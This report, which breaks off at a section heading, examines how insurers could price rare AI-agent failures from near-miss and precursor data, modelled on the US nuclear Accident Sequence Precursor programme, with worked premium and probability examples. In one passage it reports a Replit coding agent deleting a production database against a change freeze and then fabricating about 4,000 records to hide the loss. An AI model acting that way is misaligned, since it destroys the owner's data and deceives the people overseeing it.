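# Near-Miss and Precursor Reporting as Early Warning for Pricing Rare AI Failures

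## Why paid claims give late warning of rare AI failures

Near-miss reporting is the practice of recording events that could have caused harm or loss but did not, so that people can learn from them before a worse version happens. Nuclear regulators and aviation authorities have used it for decades, and some motor insurers already base premiums partly on drivers' close calls. Insurers of artificial intelligence have reason to consider it because they normally set prices from paid claims, the losses they have already compensated, and the AI failures that worry them most have produced very few. Their customers are mostly *deployers*, the firms that use an AI model, rather than the *developers* that build it.

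### How an insurer builds a premium

To set a premium, an insurer starts from the expected loss, which is how often claims happen times their average cost. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each firm in a group runs an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out tasks with little human oversight. If one firm in fifty has a claim in a given year, and the average claim costs $400,000, the expected loss is 0.02 × $400,000, or $8,000 per firm per year. The premium also has to cover the insurer's expenses, its profit and a margin for the chance that the estimate is wrong. If those take 35% of the premium, the premium is $8,000 ÷ 0.65, or about $12,300.

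*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula with the same core for AI agents. It multiplies severity, probability and exposure (ideally measured by how much AI the customer uses), then adjusts for the system's design, the customer's sector and the risk that one cause hits many customers at once.

In a mature line of business the frequency and the severity both come from *loss experience*, the record of past claims. Insurers can also adjust one customer's premium to that customer's own record, which they call *experience rating*. How far they go depends on *credibility*, a weight Z between 0 and 1:

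estimate = Z × (customer's own record) + (1 − Z) × (average of similar customers)

Under one traditional standard, an insurer gives a customer's claim frequency full weight only at 1,082 or more expected claims, enough for a 90% chance that the observed frequency is within 5% of the true one. Below that, the weight is the square root of the expected number of claims divided by 1,082. A firm with four expected claims gets a weight of about 6%. A firm with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a loss gets about 0.1%, so its clean record barely affects the estimate, and the insurer falls back on the group average, which isn't useful for rare AI losses either.

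### Five hundred years without a claim

Suppose an insurer has observed 500 deployment-years (one deployment running for one year counts as one) and has never paid a claim for a catastrophic failure. If every deployment-year carries the same independent chance p of such a failure, the chance of n deployment-years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p consistent with that record at 95% confidence solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 500 deployment-years, it is 0.6% a year.

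If the catastrophe would cost $20 million, a rate of 0.6% adds $120,000 a year to the expected loss, compared with $8,000 for the everyday claims. The insurer's catastrophe-free record is therefore compatible with a premium that is about right and with one that is too low by a factor of sixteen. The insurer would need 30,000 deployment-years without a catastrophe to lower the upper limit to one in 10,000.

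Even this is generous, because the rule assumes that the trials are independent and alike. Zhu (2026), in *Insurance of Agentic AI*, argues that agent risk meets neither condition, because many customers depend on the same few model providers and cloud platforms, and the technology keeps changing. According to the figure Trout and colleagues use, three providers account for over 80% of deployments. Five hundred firms running one model for a year therefore provide much less evidence than 500 separate trials, at least about failures that start in the model. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives a factory example in which one miscalibrated AI vision system passes a whole defective production run, and thousands of identical claims arrive together.

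Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents would be handling tasks eight times as long at the end of the year of observation as at the start, so the agents observed would not be alike.

Severity is also hard to estimate. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists AI-related losses and claims ranging from the CAD 812 Air Canada had to pay after its chatbot misinformed a passenger to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the developer Anthropic. The report treats these as one failure mode, which seems too broad, since a copyright settlement has little in common with a chatbot's false statement. But the amounts vary widely even between similar cases. A defamation suit against Google over false statements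 in its AI search summaries demands $110 million, more than 100,000 times what Air Canada had to pay, though no court has awarded that sum. The average of such a list depends almost entirely on whether it includes the largest case.

Frequency and severity also seem to be moving in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues estimate that from 2023 to 2025, public AI incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80%. They call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They also see the worst single losses getting bigger over the same period. If both trends are real, an insurer that watches its claim count will see the risk improving while the rare, expensive losses get larger.

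### The delay

The Air Canada case illustrates how long a claim can take. The airline's chatbot invented a refund policy in 2022, and the ruling against the airline came in February 2024. In the meantime, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the share of surveyed organisations using generative AI in at least one business function rose from 33% in 2023 to 65% in early 2024, according to McKinsey figures reproduced in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a report for the Geneva Association, the insurers' research body. Anyone who added the CAD 812 loss to a loss table that spring was therefore recording the behaviour of a product that predated this growth.

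Bigger claims go through more stages. First, somebody has to notice the failure, and a faulty agent often keeps running normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Then the parties have to establish what happened. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, the actuary James Li describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. It was hard to reconstruct what the agent had done and why, because the audit trail was thin and the agent does not behave the same way twice. Lawsuits often add months or years, and many end in settlements that never reach the public record. An insurer can revise its rates only after these stages, and existing customers typically pay the new rates from their next annual renewal.

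Trout and colleagues estimate that a cycle of development, use and learning takes about ten years for cars and about eight months for AI agents. If the whole chain from failure to corrected premium takes three years, that delay is tolerable for cars. For AI agents, the corrected premium would reach customers more than four product cycles after the failure that prompted it.

Meanwhile, paid claims can look reassuring. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 the cyber insurer Resilience found no losses in its portfolio from AI-specific attack routes such as prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model) or misuse of agents. People who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request accounted for 85.3% of losses. The absence of AI-specific losses could mean that agents are a minor danger to Resilience's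 customers, or that the danger is growing but has not yet led to claims.

The warning from paid claims also depends on how insurers label them. Zhu warns that if insurers file early AI claims under general cyber or professional-liability headings, they will lose the evidence they need for pricing. Some AI losses seem to have occurred already. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals reported that customers had suffered losses linked to AI.

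### Near misses, precursors and the other terms

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a software company's code tries to clear an error and sends a command to delete the production database, the live store of customer records. A permission setting blocks the command, so nobody loses anything and no claim follows. In a real case described by Trout and colleagues, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions to freeze all changes, then fabricated about 4,000 records that masked the loss.

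The *hazard* is the source of possible harm, which exists whether or not anything happens. Here, it is an agent that can send destructive commands and is connected to essential company data. The blocked deletion is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm or loss but did not.

It is also a *precursor*, which means a near miss or a degraded condition that forms part of a known path to a serious accident. Here, the agent sends the command, the permission setting fails to block it, and the company cannot restore its backup. A backup system that stopped working a month ago is a precursor too, even if no event has taken place. A near miss that nobody can place on such a path is not a precursor. A precursor's *conditional loss probability* is how likely it was to end in a loss, given what had already failed. Adding up these probabilities over many precursors is one way to estimate a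 loss rate without waiting for losses.

In this report, *incident* covers both harmful events and near misses, so the Replit deletion and the blocked deletion both count. Some laws and databases use the word more narrowly, and we note this where it matters.

Paid claims are a *lagging indicator*, meaning they change after the risk has changed. A *leading indicator* changes before losses do. The number of blocked deletions per thousand agent tasks might be one, and the company could collect it cheaply through *telemetry*, data that a system automatically records about its own behaviour. An insurer would still have to show that this number changes before losses do.

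### The market in late 2026

Most AI cover today is accidental. *Silent cover* is insurance that may pay for AI losses because the policy neither includes nor excludes them. Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, spread across cyber, general liability, directors' liability and technology policies. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents, and critics quoted in the trade press have pointed out that the company gains if specialist AI cover grows. But another study, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also found older policies exposed to AI losses that their drafters had not considered. It compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using mostly public material.

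Insurers are now trying to exclude AI losses from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms behind most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions during 2026. It also reports, citing the news site The Information, that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. One filing, by W.R. Berkley, would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

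An insurer that files an exclusion may still choose not to use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its own. Jergler (2026) reports in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* that one of the drafters of the standard forms, when asked, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Saini (2026) reports in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

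A small specialist market sells *affirmative* cover, which explicitly covers AI losses. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays when a model's performance drops below an agreed threshold. Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest deployments will need limits 10 to 100 times higher. The market does not seem to be small for lack of demand. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people involved in buying corporate insurance in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it.

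None of this adds much to the claims record. Silent cover scatters AI losses across half a dozen kinds of policy, and excluded losses never become paid claims. Only the specialist insurers, which are small, will learn from what they pay out.

### Pricing without claims

Insurers have estimated rare risks with little data before. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years. A later study found them right to within an order of magnitude, while a government report of the time had estimated one per 20,000. For AI, Zhu recommends basing prices on scenarios and on the permissions a customer has given its agents, arguing that market practices will be set by the time a full claims history exists. Trout and colleagues would rely on tests of the customer's system, including deliberate attempts to break it. They also want insurers to pool near-miss data,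 and both they and CSIS propose a shared database modelled on aviation's.

Near misses have an advantage over scenarios and tests because they come from real use of the deployed system. But they can help set a premium only if they carry usable information about rare losses. A rise in blocked deletions could mean that agents have become more reckless, but it could equally mean that more companies have set their permissions properly or that someone switched on the logging. The deletions that a permission setting blocks may also have different causes from the one that eventually gets through.

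The second is whether deployers will reveal them. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market, quoted by CSIS, described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI", so the customer holds the logs. Jia and colleagues found that firms that had experienced severe AI failures were keener to buy cover, which suggests that some buyers know things about their own risk that an insurer would like to know. The company with the blocked deletion can choose whether to report it to the insurer that sets its premium.

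## Engineering analysis of events: the nuclear precursor programme

In the 1970s, nuclear regulators had much the same problem as AI insurers have now. They wanted to know how likely a reactor was to suffer severe damage to its core, the part that holds the fuel, but there were hardly any such accidents to learn from. In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started the Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) programme, in which engineers calculate how close events at real plants came to damaging the core.

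### A rehearsal for Three Mile Island

The government had already tried to estimate the risk from theory. WASH-1400, a 1975 reactor safety study, set out the ways an accident could unfold and combined the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators for each one. It estimated one accident per 20,000 reactor-years, but nuclear insurers at the time did not share that estimate.

The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) traces the programme to a 1978 review of the WASH-1400 reactor safety study. The reviewers, the Lewis Committee, wanted the NRC to make more use of operating data and to analyse precursors as they occurred, using the study's methods. About six months later, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its feedwater, a relief valve stuck open, and part of the core melted. Work on precursors began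 in June 1979.

A similar event had already occurred in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal cut the water supply to a steam generator, and a relief valve of the same kind opened nine times and then stuck open, but the core survived. NRC analysts later estimated a one in 1,000 chance that this event would have ended in core damage, but the programme that scores such events did not exist in 1977.

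In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) went through about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979, picked 529 for detailed review and identified 169 precursors. The worst, apart from Three Mile Island, was a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama. An engineer checking for air leaks with a candle set cables alight, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. In its current list, the NRC puts the chance that the fire would have ended in core damage at 40%.

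From these events, Minarick and Kukielka estimated the frequency of severe core damage at between 1.7 × 10⁻³ and 4.5 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, or one case per 220 to 590 reactor-years. The insurers' one in 400 falls inside that range. According to a later account by the NRC, the study was controversial because the figure was so high. The estimate was also unreliable, because Three Mile Island alone supplied about half of it and adding up conditional probabilities in this way introduces its own bias. William Cottrell, who ran the centre that did the work, wrote in the preface that the estimate could be two or three times too low or as much as a hundred times too high.

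### From an event report to a probability

US law requires plant operators to send the NRC a *licensee event report* when certain things go wrong. A contractor, Idaho National Laboratory, checks each report against a list of criteria for further analysis, such as an unplanned shutdown with complications, a loss of power from the grid or the failure of a safety system. The reviewer can also select any event that, in their experience, could have led to core damage. This screening removes about 85% of reports.

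An NRC analyst reviews the remaining events. The analyst rules out many of them because a rough calculation shows little risk even on pessimistic assumptions, or because the faulty equipment could still have done its job. The analyst also looks for other faults at the same plant that overlapped in time, since losing two safety systems at once can be far more dangerous than losing them a month apart.

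For events that remain after this review, the analyst uses a computer model of the particular plant. The NRC keeps one of these Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models for every reactor. Each contains *event trees* and *fault trees*. An event tree starts with a disturbance, such as a loss of grid power, and branches at every safety function according to whether it works. Each path ends in either a safe state or core damage. Fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches by tracing the failure of a function back to its possible causes, such as a pump that does not start or an operator who closes the wrong valve.

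The analyst then changes the model to match the event. Equipment that failed is set to TRUE, meaning that its failure is certain. All other equipment keeps its ordinary failure probability, even if it worked during the event. The analyst also considers whether the crew could have repaired something or found another way to cool the core. The result is the *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), the nuclear version of the conditional loss probability.

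Suppose a plant loses power from the grid (the figures here are invented). It has two diesel generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the operators have a 95% chance of restoring power before the core overheats. If both generators are available when the grid fails, the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 2 × 10⁻⁵. If one was out of service for maintenance, the analyst replaces its 0.02 with 1, and the CCDP rises to 10⁻³, fifty times as high. Real models are much larger, and they allow for a single cause that disables both generators.

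Often no disturbance has occurred. For example, a generator fails a routine test, and engineers work out that it could not have run at any time in the past three months, during which the grid stayed up. For such a *degraded condition*, the analyst calculates the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the period of the fault. If the plant in the example loses grid power once in 25 years on average, the chance of an outage within three months is about 1%. The broken generator therefore raised the probability of core damage by 0.01 × (10⁻³ − 2 × 10⁻⁵), or roughly 10⁻⁵.

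This second calculation matters for early warning because it quantifies a weakness that no event has yet exposed. An insurer that waited for blocked accidents would miss that weakness.

A second analyst and a manager check every result. Since 2024 the plant's operator has also had 30 days to comment on a preliminary precursor analysis, and these comments can correct mistakes about how the plant works. Operators who want credit for a backup system have to show that it existed at the time, that procedures for using it were in place and that staff had trained on it.

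### Three thresholds and an exception

The NRC uses the word precursor more narrowly than most people, counting an event only if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 10⁻⁶. It calls a precursor *important* from 10⁻⁴ and *significant* from 10⁻³, and significant precursors go into reports to Congress. The NRC's list of significant precursors has 57 entries, going back to 1969. Only four date from after 1990, and the latest is from 2002.

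The threshold can be higher for an *initiating event*, which disrupts the plant's operation. The NRC uses the plant's model to calculate the figure for a permanent loss of feedwater and of the condenser, the usual means of removing heat, with all the safety equipment intact. If that figure exceeds 10⁻⁶, it becomes the threshold for that plant. This rule keeps routine shutdowns out of the count.

It also excludes some events that were far from routine. In March 2024 a main transformer at the Waterford plant in Louisiana failed and caught fire, and the reactor shut down automatically. *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) describes how the fire badly damaged a second transformer, so a diesel generator had to power one of the plant's two safety-related electrical systems. The feedwater control valves went into manual mode and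 too much water flowed. The reactor cooled, and its pressure fell far enough to trigger the emergency injection signal. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out.

The analyst calculated a CCDP of 6 × 10⁻⁶, below Waterford's threshold of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵, so the event was not a precursor. A loss of grid power at South Texas 1 that July was a precursor, even though its score was only 4 × 10⁻⁶. Another precursor occurred at Waterford in October, when a diesel generator failed a test but caused no harm.

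| Event | What went wrong | Score | NRC category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | Cable fire disabled emergency cooling | 4 × 10⁻¹ | Significant |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Corroded reactor lid, plus faults in emergency cooling | 6 × 10⁻³ | Significant |
| Catawba 2, 1996 | Lost grid power; one generator's breaker did not close | 2 × 10⁻³ | Significant |
| Davis-Besse, 1977 | Relief valve stuck open | 10⁻³ | Significant |
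| Waterford, March 2024 | Transformer fire and automatic shutdown | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | None |
| South Texas 1, July 2024 | Lost grid power | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | Precursor |

An insurer adopting this method would do better to use the scores than the labels. The scores in the table differ by a factor of up to 100,000, and the label given to the lowest-scoring events depends partly on which plant had them.

Another advantage is speed. The analyst finished analysing the Waterford fire on July 3, 2024, fifteen weeks after it happened. Few large liability claims would have moved past the first exchange of letters by then.

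### A decade in which two events carried most of the risk

The NRC publishes its findings every year and released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in June 2026. Hunter reports that operators filed 165 event reports in 2024. The first screening removed 141, and analysts examined the other 24. Eight of these yielded nine precursors, because one report concerned two reactors. Inspectors supplied a tenth precursor, involving the Waterford generator, for which the operator had filed no event report.

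Six of the ten involved diesel generators or the equipment that keeps them running. For eight of the ten, the NRC reused a rating from its separate inspection process. Each rating is a colour that stands for a range of ΔCDP. White, for instance, means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, which is precise enough for sorting events but rather coarse for pricing.

From 2015 to 2024 the NRC found 74 precursors, the lowest ten-year total in the programme's history. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* describes 109 from 1982 and 1983 alone. The total showed no statistically significant trend within the recent decade, which Hunter takes as a sign that the industry's risk management and the NRC's oversight are working. That may be right, but the average is only about seven precursors a year, and chance alone would move the yearly count up or down by nearly three, so a modest deterioration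 could easily go unnoticed.

Diesel generator failures may be an example of an early warning. The NRC found 16 precursors involving such failures in the three years to 2024, equal to the record from 1990 to 1992. The ten-year trend for this group is still not statistically significant, but an insurer would want to know about these precursors long before there was enough data to tell whether the trend was real.

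Counting also treats all precursors as equal, although they differ in risk. The NRC therefore also publishes the *ASP index*, which adds up the risk from all precursors in a year and averages it over the plants. A fault that lasted 18 months contributes to the index for that whole time, whereas the count includes it once. The index shows no trend for the decade either.

The index does show that the risk was concentrated in a few events. Two losses of grid power, the only important precursors of the decade, account for about 65% of the total risk, and the other 72 events share the remaining 35%. On average, each of the two contributed as much risk as 67 of the others. A list of precursors that missed only those two would have given an almost correct count of events but left out most of the risk. The index therefore also depends heavily on whether the analysts scored those two events correctly.

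Precursors became much rarer from 1969 to 2023. The NRC thinks safety has improved, but it warns against relying on these data alone because its methods changed over that period. Until 1992, analysts used simplified calculations that may have overstated the risk of some events. But the early screening excluded failures that left a backup working, so the counts from the 1970s and 1980s are probably too low.

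### Davis-Besse, 2002

The last significant precursor was found at Davis-Besse, a plant that had an event like the Three Mile Island accident before that accident happened. In February 2002 the plant shut down for refuelling and an inspection of the nozzles that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. On March 6 workers were repairing a cracked nozzle when it tipped over. The next day, according to the NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, they cleared the deposits around it and found a large hole in the steel.

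The cooling water in such a reactor contains boric acid. The water had probably been leaking through the crack for six to eight years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of carbon steel. Only the stainless steel lining was left, which was less than a centimetre thick and was not designed to hold the pressure. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, the lining had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

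Later that year the operator, FirstEnergy, discovered two more faults. After a leak, water collects in a sump at the bottom of the building, and pumps return it to the core. At Davis-Besse, loose debris and unsuitable paint could have blocked the sump. Even a little debris would probably have made the high-pressure pumps break down.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assesses the three faults together over one year and estimates a ΔCDP of 6 × 10⁻³. Most of that comes from one path, in which a large break in the cooling system is followed by a blocked sump. The plant's model normally put the probability of such a break at five in a million per year, but the analysts raised it 6,000-fold, to 3%, because of the corroded lid. They put the chance that debris would then block the sump at 20%, and the chance that the blockage would lead to core damage at 80%. Multiplying the three probabilities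 gives 4.8 × 10⁻³. The analysts also assumed that the high-pressure pumps were certain to fail once they had to draw on sump water.

Scored separately, the lid came out above 10⁻⁴, the sump somewhere from the low 10⁻⁶ range to the middle of the 10⁻⁵ range, and the pumps around 10⁻⁶. The combination was so much worse because a leak from the lid would have required the equipment that was likely to fail. An assessor who scored the three as separate near misses would have overlooked this dependence.

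The result is less precise than it looks. Nobody knew how fast the hole had grown, so the NRC asked experts and built probability distributions from their answers. The analysts varied their assumptions instead of calculating an uncertainty range for the total, and different assumptions about the sump alone moved the result from a few in 1,000 to nearly one in ten. The analysis also took nearly three years from the discovery, compared with fifteen weeks at Waterford.

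### The signs before the discovery

Signs of the leak had been visible for years. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers had to clean the containment air coolers nine times in 1999, after several years in which they had needed no cleaning. Boric acid clogged the air monitors. In 1996 and 1998 staff found rust-coloured deposits on the lid and blamed old leaks from the flanges above it, even though the flanges had almost stopped leaking. The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concludes that the staff should have recognised the colour as a sign of corroding steel.

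FirstEnergy later acknowledged that the problems "were all recognised, but no collective significance was recognised". Total leakage rarely exceeded 20% of the permitted limit, and staff came to treat the cleaning as part of the job. NRC inspectors also knew about some of the deposits, but GAO found that the inspectors did not understand what the deposits could mean and did not fully pass the information on. The NRC also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded FirstEnergy as a "good performer".

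The NRC's own task force found that the NRC and the industry had discussed the possibility of this type of damage in 1993, although the NRC has called it unforeseen. They judged it unlikely because they expected inspections to find a leaking nozzle before it did much damage to the lid, but nobody checked whether the inspections were good enough for that. *Lessons Learned Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a US Energy Department review, is more forgiving. It contrasts the case with the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia. Earlier O-ring damage and foam strikes pointed plainly to those accidents, at least in hindsight, whereas the signs at Davis-Besse were less obviously connected with a hole in the reactor.

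Either way, the precursor programme would probably not have provided a warning. An air cooler that needs cleaning but still works is not a failed safety system, so a report about it would most likely have been rejected at the first screening. Frequent cleaning was a leading indicator, but no one had connected it to a sequence of events that ended in core damage. The programme measured how close the plant had come to core damage only after a nozzle had tipped over and exposed the hole.

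Before the discovery, cracks at another plant had led the NRC to ask operators to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until the end of March 2002, and the two sides settled on mid-February, partly because of an NRC probabilistic risk estimate. GAO's consultants found that the estimate was flawed and too low, and that its uncertainty was probably large enough to make it of doubtful use. Even this low estimate exceeded the level of risk that the NRC generally accepts.

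### Reports, similar plants and a model

The method depends on compulsory reporting. According to GAO, a plant operator typically writes several thousand internal reports a year about conditions that need attention. The whole industry sent the NRC only 165 event reports in 2024, so the reporting rule screens out most conditions before any analyst sees them. Operators have reason to comply because the NRC stations inspectors at every plant and can fine operators for providing incomplete or inaccurate information. It proposed such fines for two operators in fiscal year 2003. Over the past decade, about half of all precursors came from inspection findings.

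The plants also resemble one another and change slowly. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* counts 95 reactors under NRC oversight. Hunter sorts them into two types, and most have run for decades. Analysts can therefore pool experience across plants and estimate, for example, that a diesel generator is out for maintenance 1.48% of the time. AI developers replace their models within months, so they don't build up a comparable record.

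The analysis also depends on the SPAR models, which encode decades of work on how reactor accidents unfold. Without them, an analyst could describe the Waterford fire but not say whether it was worse than a broken generator. The programme also aims to correct the models when a real event shows that they lack a shared cause of failure or a way for operators to recover.

### What a score leaves out

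A score covers only the accident paths in the model. Most SPAR models still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts have to make a rough judgement about them from other studies. The NRC added earthquakes to all the models only in 2017 and high winds in 2020. Before that, analysts normally left these hazards out when they scored a degraded condition, so the same pump failure could get different scores in 2015 and 2021.

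Davis-Besse exposed a subtler gap. The risk model included a large break in the cooling system, but the probability assigned to that break did not account for acid corroding the reactor's lid. Analysts could correct the estimate once they had seen the hole, but nothing in the method would have led them to look for it.

Incomplete reporting also hides combinations of failures. Operators do not usually have to report the failure of one unit when a backup remains, so an analyst may never learn that two such failures overlapped. The NRC searches back a year at most for overlapping faults. If a relevant report arrives after an analysis is complete, the NRC does not redo that analysis, but it looks for the overlap again if the new report passes screening.

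Management is harder still to model in a fault tree. The task force on Davis-Besse described deferred repairs, overstretched engineers and managers who did not ask questions. GAO wanted the NRC to develop a way to spot such decline early, but the NRC refused because it said this would amount to managing the plants. Insurers have less reason to hold back, since they often ask about a customer's management before offering cover.

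The score also stops at core damage and assigns no cost to it. The reactor at Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years while FirstEnergy made considerable repairs. The NRC considered this a near miss because the core was never harmed, but an insurer that had covered the owner's repairs or lost output would have faced a claim.

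## How precursor counts become an estimate of loss, and where the estimate fails

A conditional loss probability describes one event. An insurer needs a rate, meaning the number of losses to expect per year of use. The simplest way to get one is to add up the conditional loss probabilities of all the precursors in a period and divide by the exposure:

loss rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ T

Here n is the number of precursors, p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities, and T is the exposure in reactor-years or deployment-years. Cottrell, Minarick and colleagues (1984) extended Minarick and Kukielka's nuclear study to 1980 and 1981, and took the formula from the engineers Apostolakis and Mosleh.

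*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) derives the estimate from a list of every sequence of failures that could end in an accident, assuming that each sequence has to pass through its own precursor. The expected number of accidents is the probability that each precursor occurs, multiplied by the probability that it then leads to an accident, summed over all precursors. Nobody knows how likely each precursor is to occur, so the analyst replaces that probability with one if the precursor occurred and zero if it didn't. The estimate is then the sum of the conditional probabilities of an accident for the precursors that occurred.

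### A hundred precursors and half a loss

As an invented example, suppose an insurer covers 500 AI deployments for a year. Precursors occur 0.2 times per deployment-year, and each has a 0.005 chance of becoming a loss. The true loss rate is 0.2 × 0.005, or one loss per 1,000 deployment-years. Over the year, the insurer can expect 100 precursors but only 0.5 losses.

If precursors occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the standard deviation is the square root of the mean. When the expected number of precursors is 100, the standard deviation is 10, an error of 10%. When the expected number of losses is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.7, an error of 141%. There is a 61% chance (e⁻⁰·⁵) that the insurer sees no losses, and if it sees one, it will estimate twice the true rate. To estimate the rate from claims with an error of 10%, the insurer would need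 100 losses, or about 100,000 deployment-years.

Suppose a model update doubles the precursor rate. In the first three months, the insurer can expect 50 precursors instead of 25, which is five standard deviations above normal. Over a year, it can expect one loss instead of half a loss, but there is still a 37% chance of none.

This works only if precursors stay as dangerous as they were. At American reactors they apparently became less dangerous, according to Sattison's *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (2004). Precursors were no rarer in 1980 and 1981 than in the decade before, but the estimated frequency of core damage fell from 2.3 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Sattison credits more reliable systems, extra protection and fewer linked failures. Part of the drop may instead reflect the Three Mile Island accident, which happened in the earlier period.

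### A probability that may be wrong by a factor of ten

The 10% error covers only chance variation in the number of precursors, not any mistake in the 0.005 figure. Motor insurers can check such a figure against their many claims, but insurers of AI catastrophes would have to get it some other way.

If the true value could be anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.05, the loss rate is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 deployment-years. For a $20 million catastrophe, the expected loss per deployment is then between $2,000 and $200,000 a year. Sampling error moves the central figure of $20,000 by only about $2,000. Collecting more precursors would not narrow the range, because a mistake that affects every score does not average out.

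A tenfold difference is plausible. After the first nuclear study came out in 1982, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, re-scored 48 of the study's 52 highest-ranked events. *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (Basin, Erdmann and colleagues, 1983) compares the two sets of estimates. INPO's were lower for all but one event, and lower by more than a factor of ten for over half of them. For the Browns Ferry fire, the study put the chance of core damage at 39%, while INPO put it at less than 0.4%. Both used similar event trees, but the study treated the loss of high-pressure cooling as certain, and INPO gave it a 5% chance.

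Basin and colleagues blame a systematic difference in outlook between the two groups. The reviewers' company had done much of the original work, so they were not fully independent. An AI deployer and its insurer would have even more clearly conflicting interests in the score for a blocked deletion.

Engineers in the same programme also revised their estimates. The 1982 study put the chance that a reactor's backup feedwater system would fail when needed at 1.1 × 10⁻³. Two years later Cottrell and colleagues put it at 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, although seven of the eight failures they used had also been used for the earlier figure. They had sorted the failures by how easily staff could have fixed them in time, and on that basis counted the eight as 2.14 failures.

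An insurer can at least use its own claims to rule out the highest values. If the true probability were 0.05, 100 precursors would produce five losses on average, and the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. By the rule of three, 100 independent precursors without a loss put the upper limit at about 0.03. But the insurer can't use these claims to tell 0.005 from 0.0005, because both would usually produce no losses.

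A constant error also matters less for comparisons. If every score is ten times too high, a customer with twice another's total score for the same exposure is still twice as risky. Basin and colleagues likewise thought the nuclear scores were good enough to rank events but not to use as absolute probabilities.

### Seventy-four precursors worth about five

The example gave every precursor the same probability. When the probabilities differ, the sampling error depends mostly on the largest ones, and statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*:

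effective number = (p₁ + … + pₙ)² ÷ (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

For n equal probabilities, the effective number is n. The error of the total is roughly one divided by the square root of the effective number.

Two of the 74 nuclear precursors in Hunter's ten-year record carried about 65% of the risk. If those two carried equal risk and the other 72 split the rest equally, each of the two had a 32.5% share and each of the others had about 0.5%. The squares of all the shares add up to 0.213, so the effective number of precursors is 1 ÷ 0.213, or 4.7. The record therefore has an error of about 46%, instead of the 12% it would have if all 74 were equally risky.

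Wheatley and colleagues count five core-damage accidents at commercial power plants worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years. This gives a rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, so the upper bound is ten times the lower. A decade of American precursors provided about as much information about the accident rate as these five accidents.

Three of those five accidents happened at Fukushima Daiichi after a single earthquake and tsunami, and Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute whether to count them as three. AI insurers will face this question often. If a faulty model update causes a near miss at each of ten customers, the insurer has learned about only one update. An estimate from a hundred precursors that come in ten such batches has an error of about 32%, even if all their scores are equal. *A Bayesian method for analyzing dependencies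 in precursor data* (Bier and Yi, 1995) offers a statistical treatment of dependence between precursors.

### Counting the same danger twice

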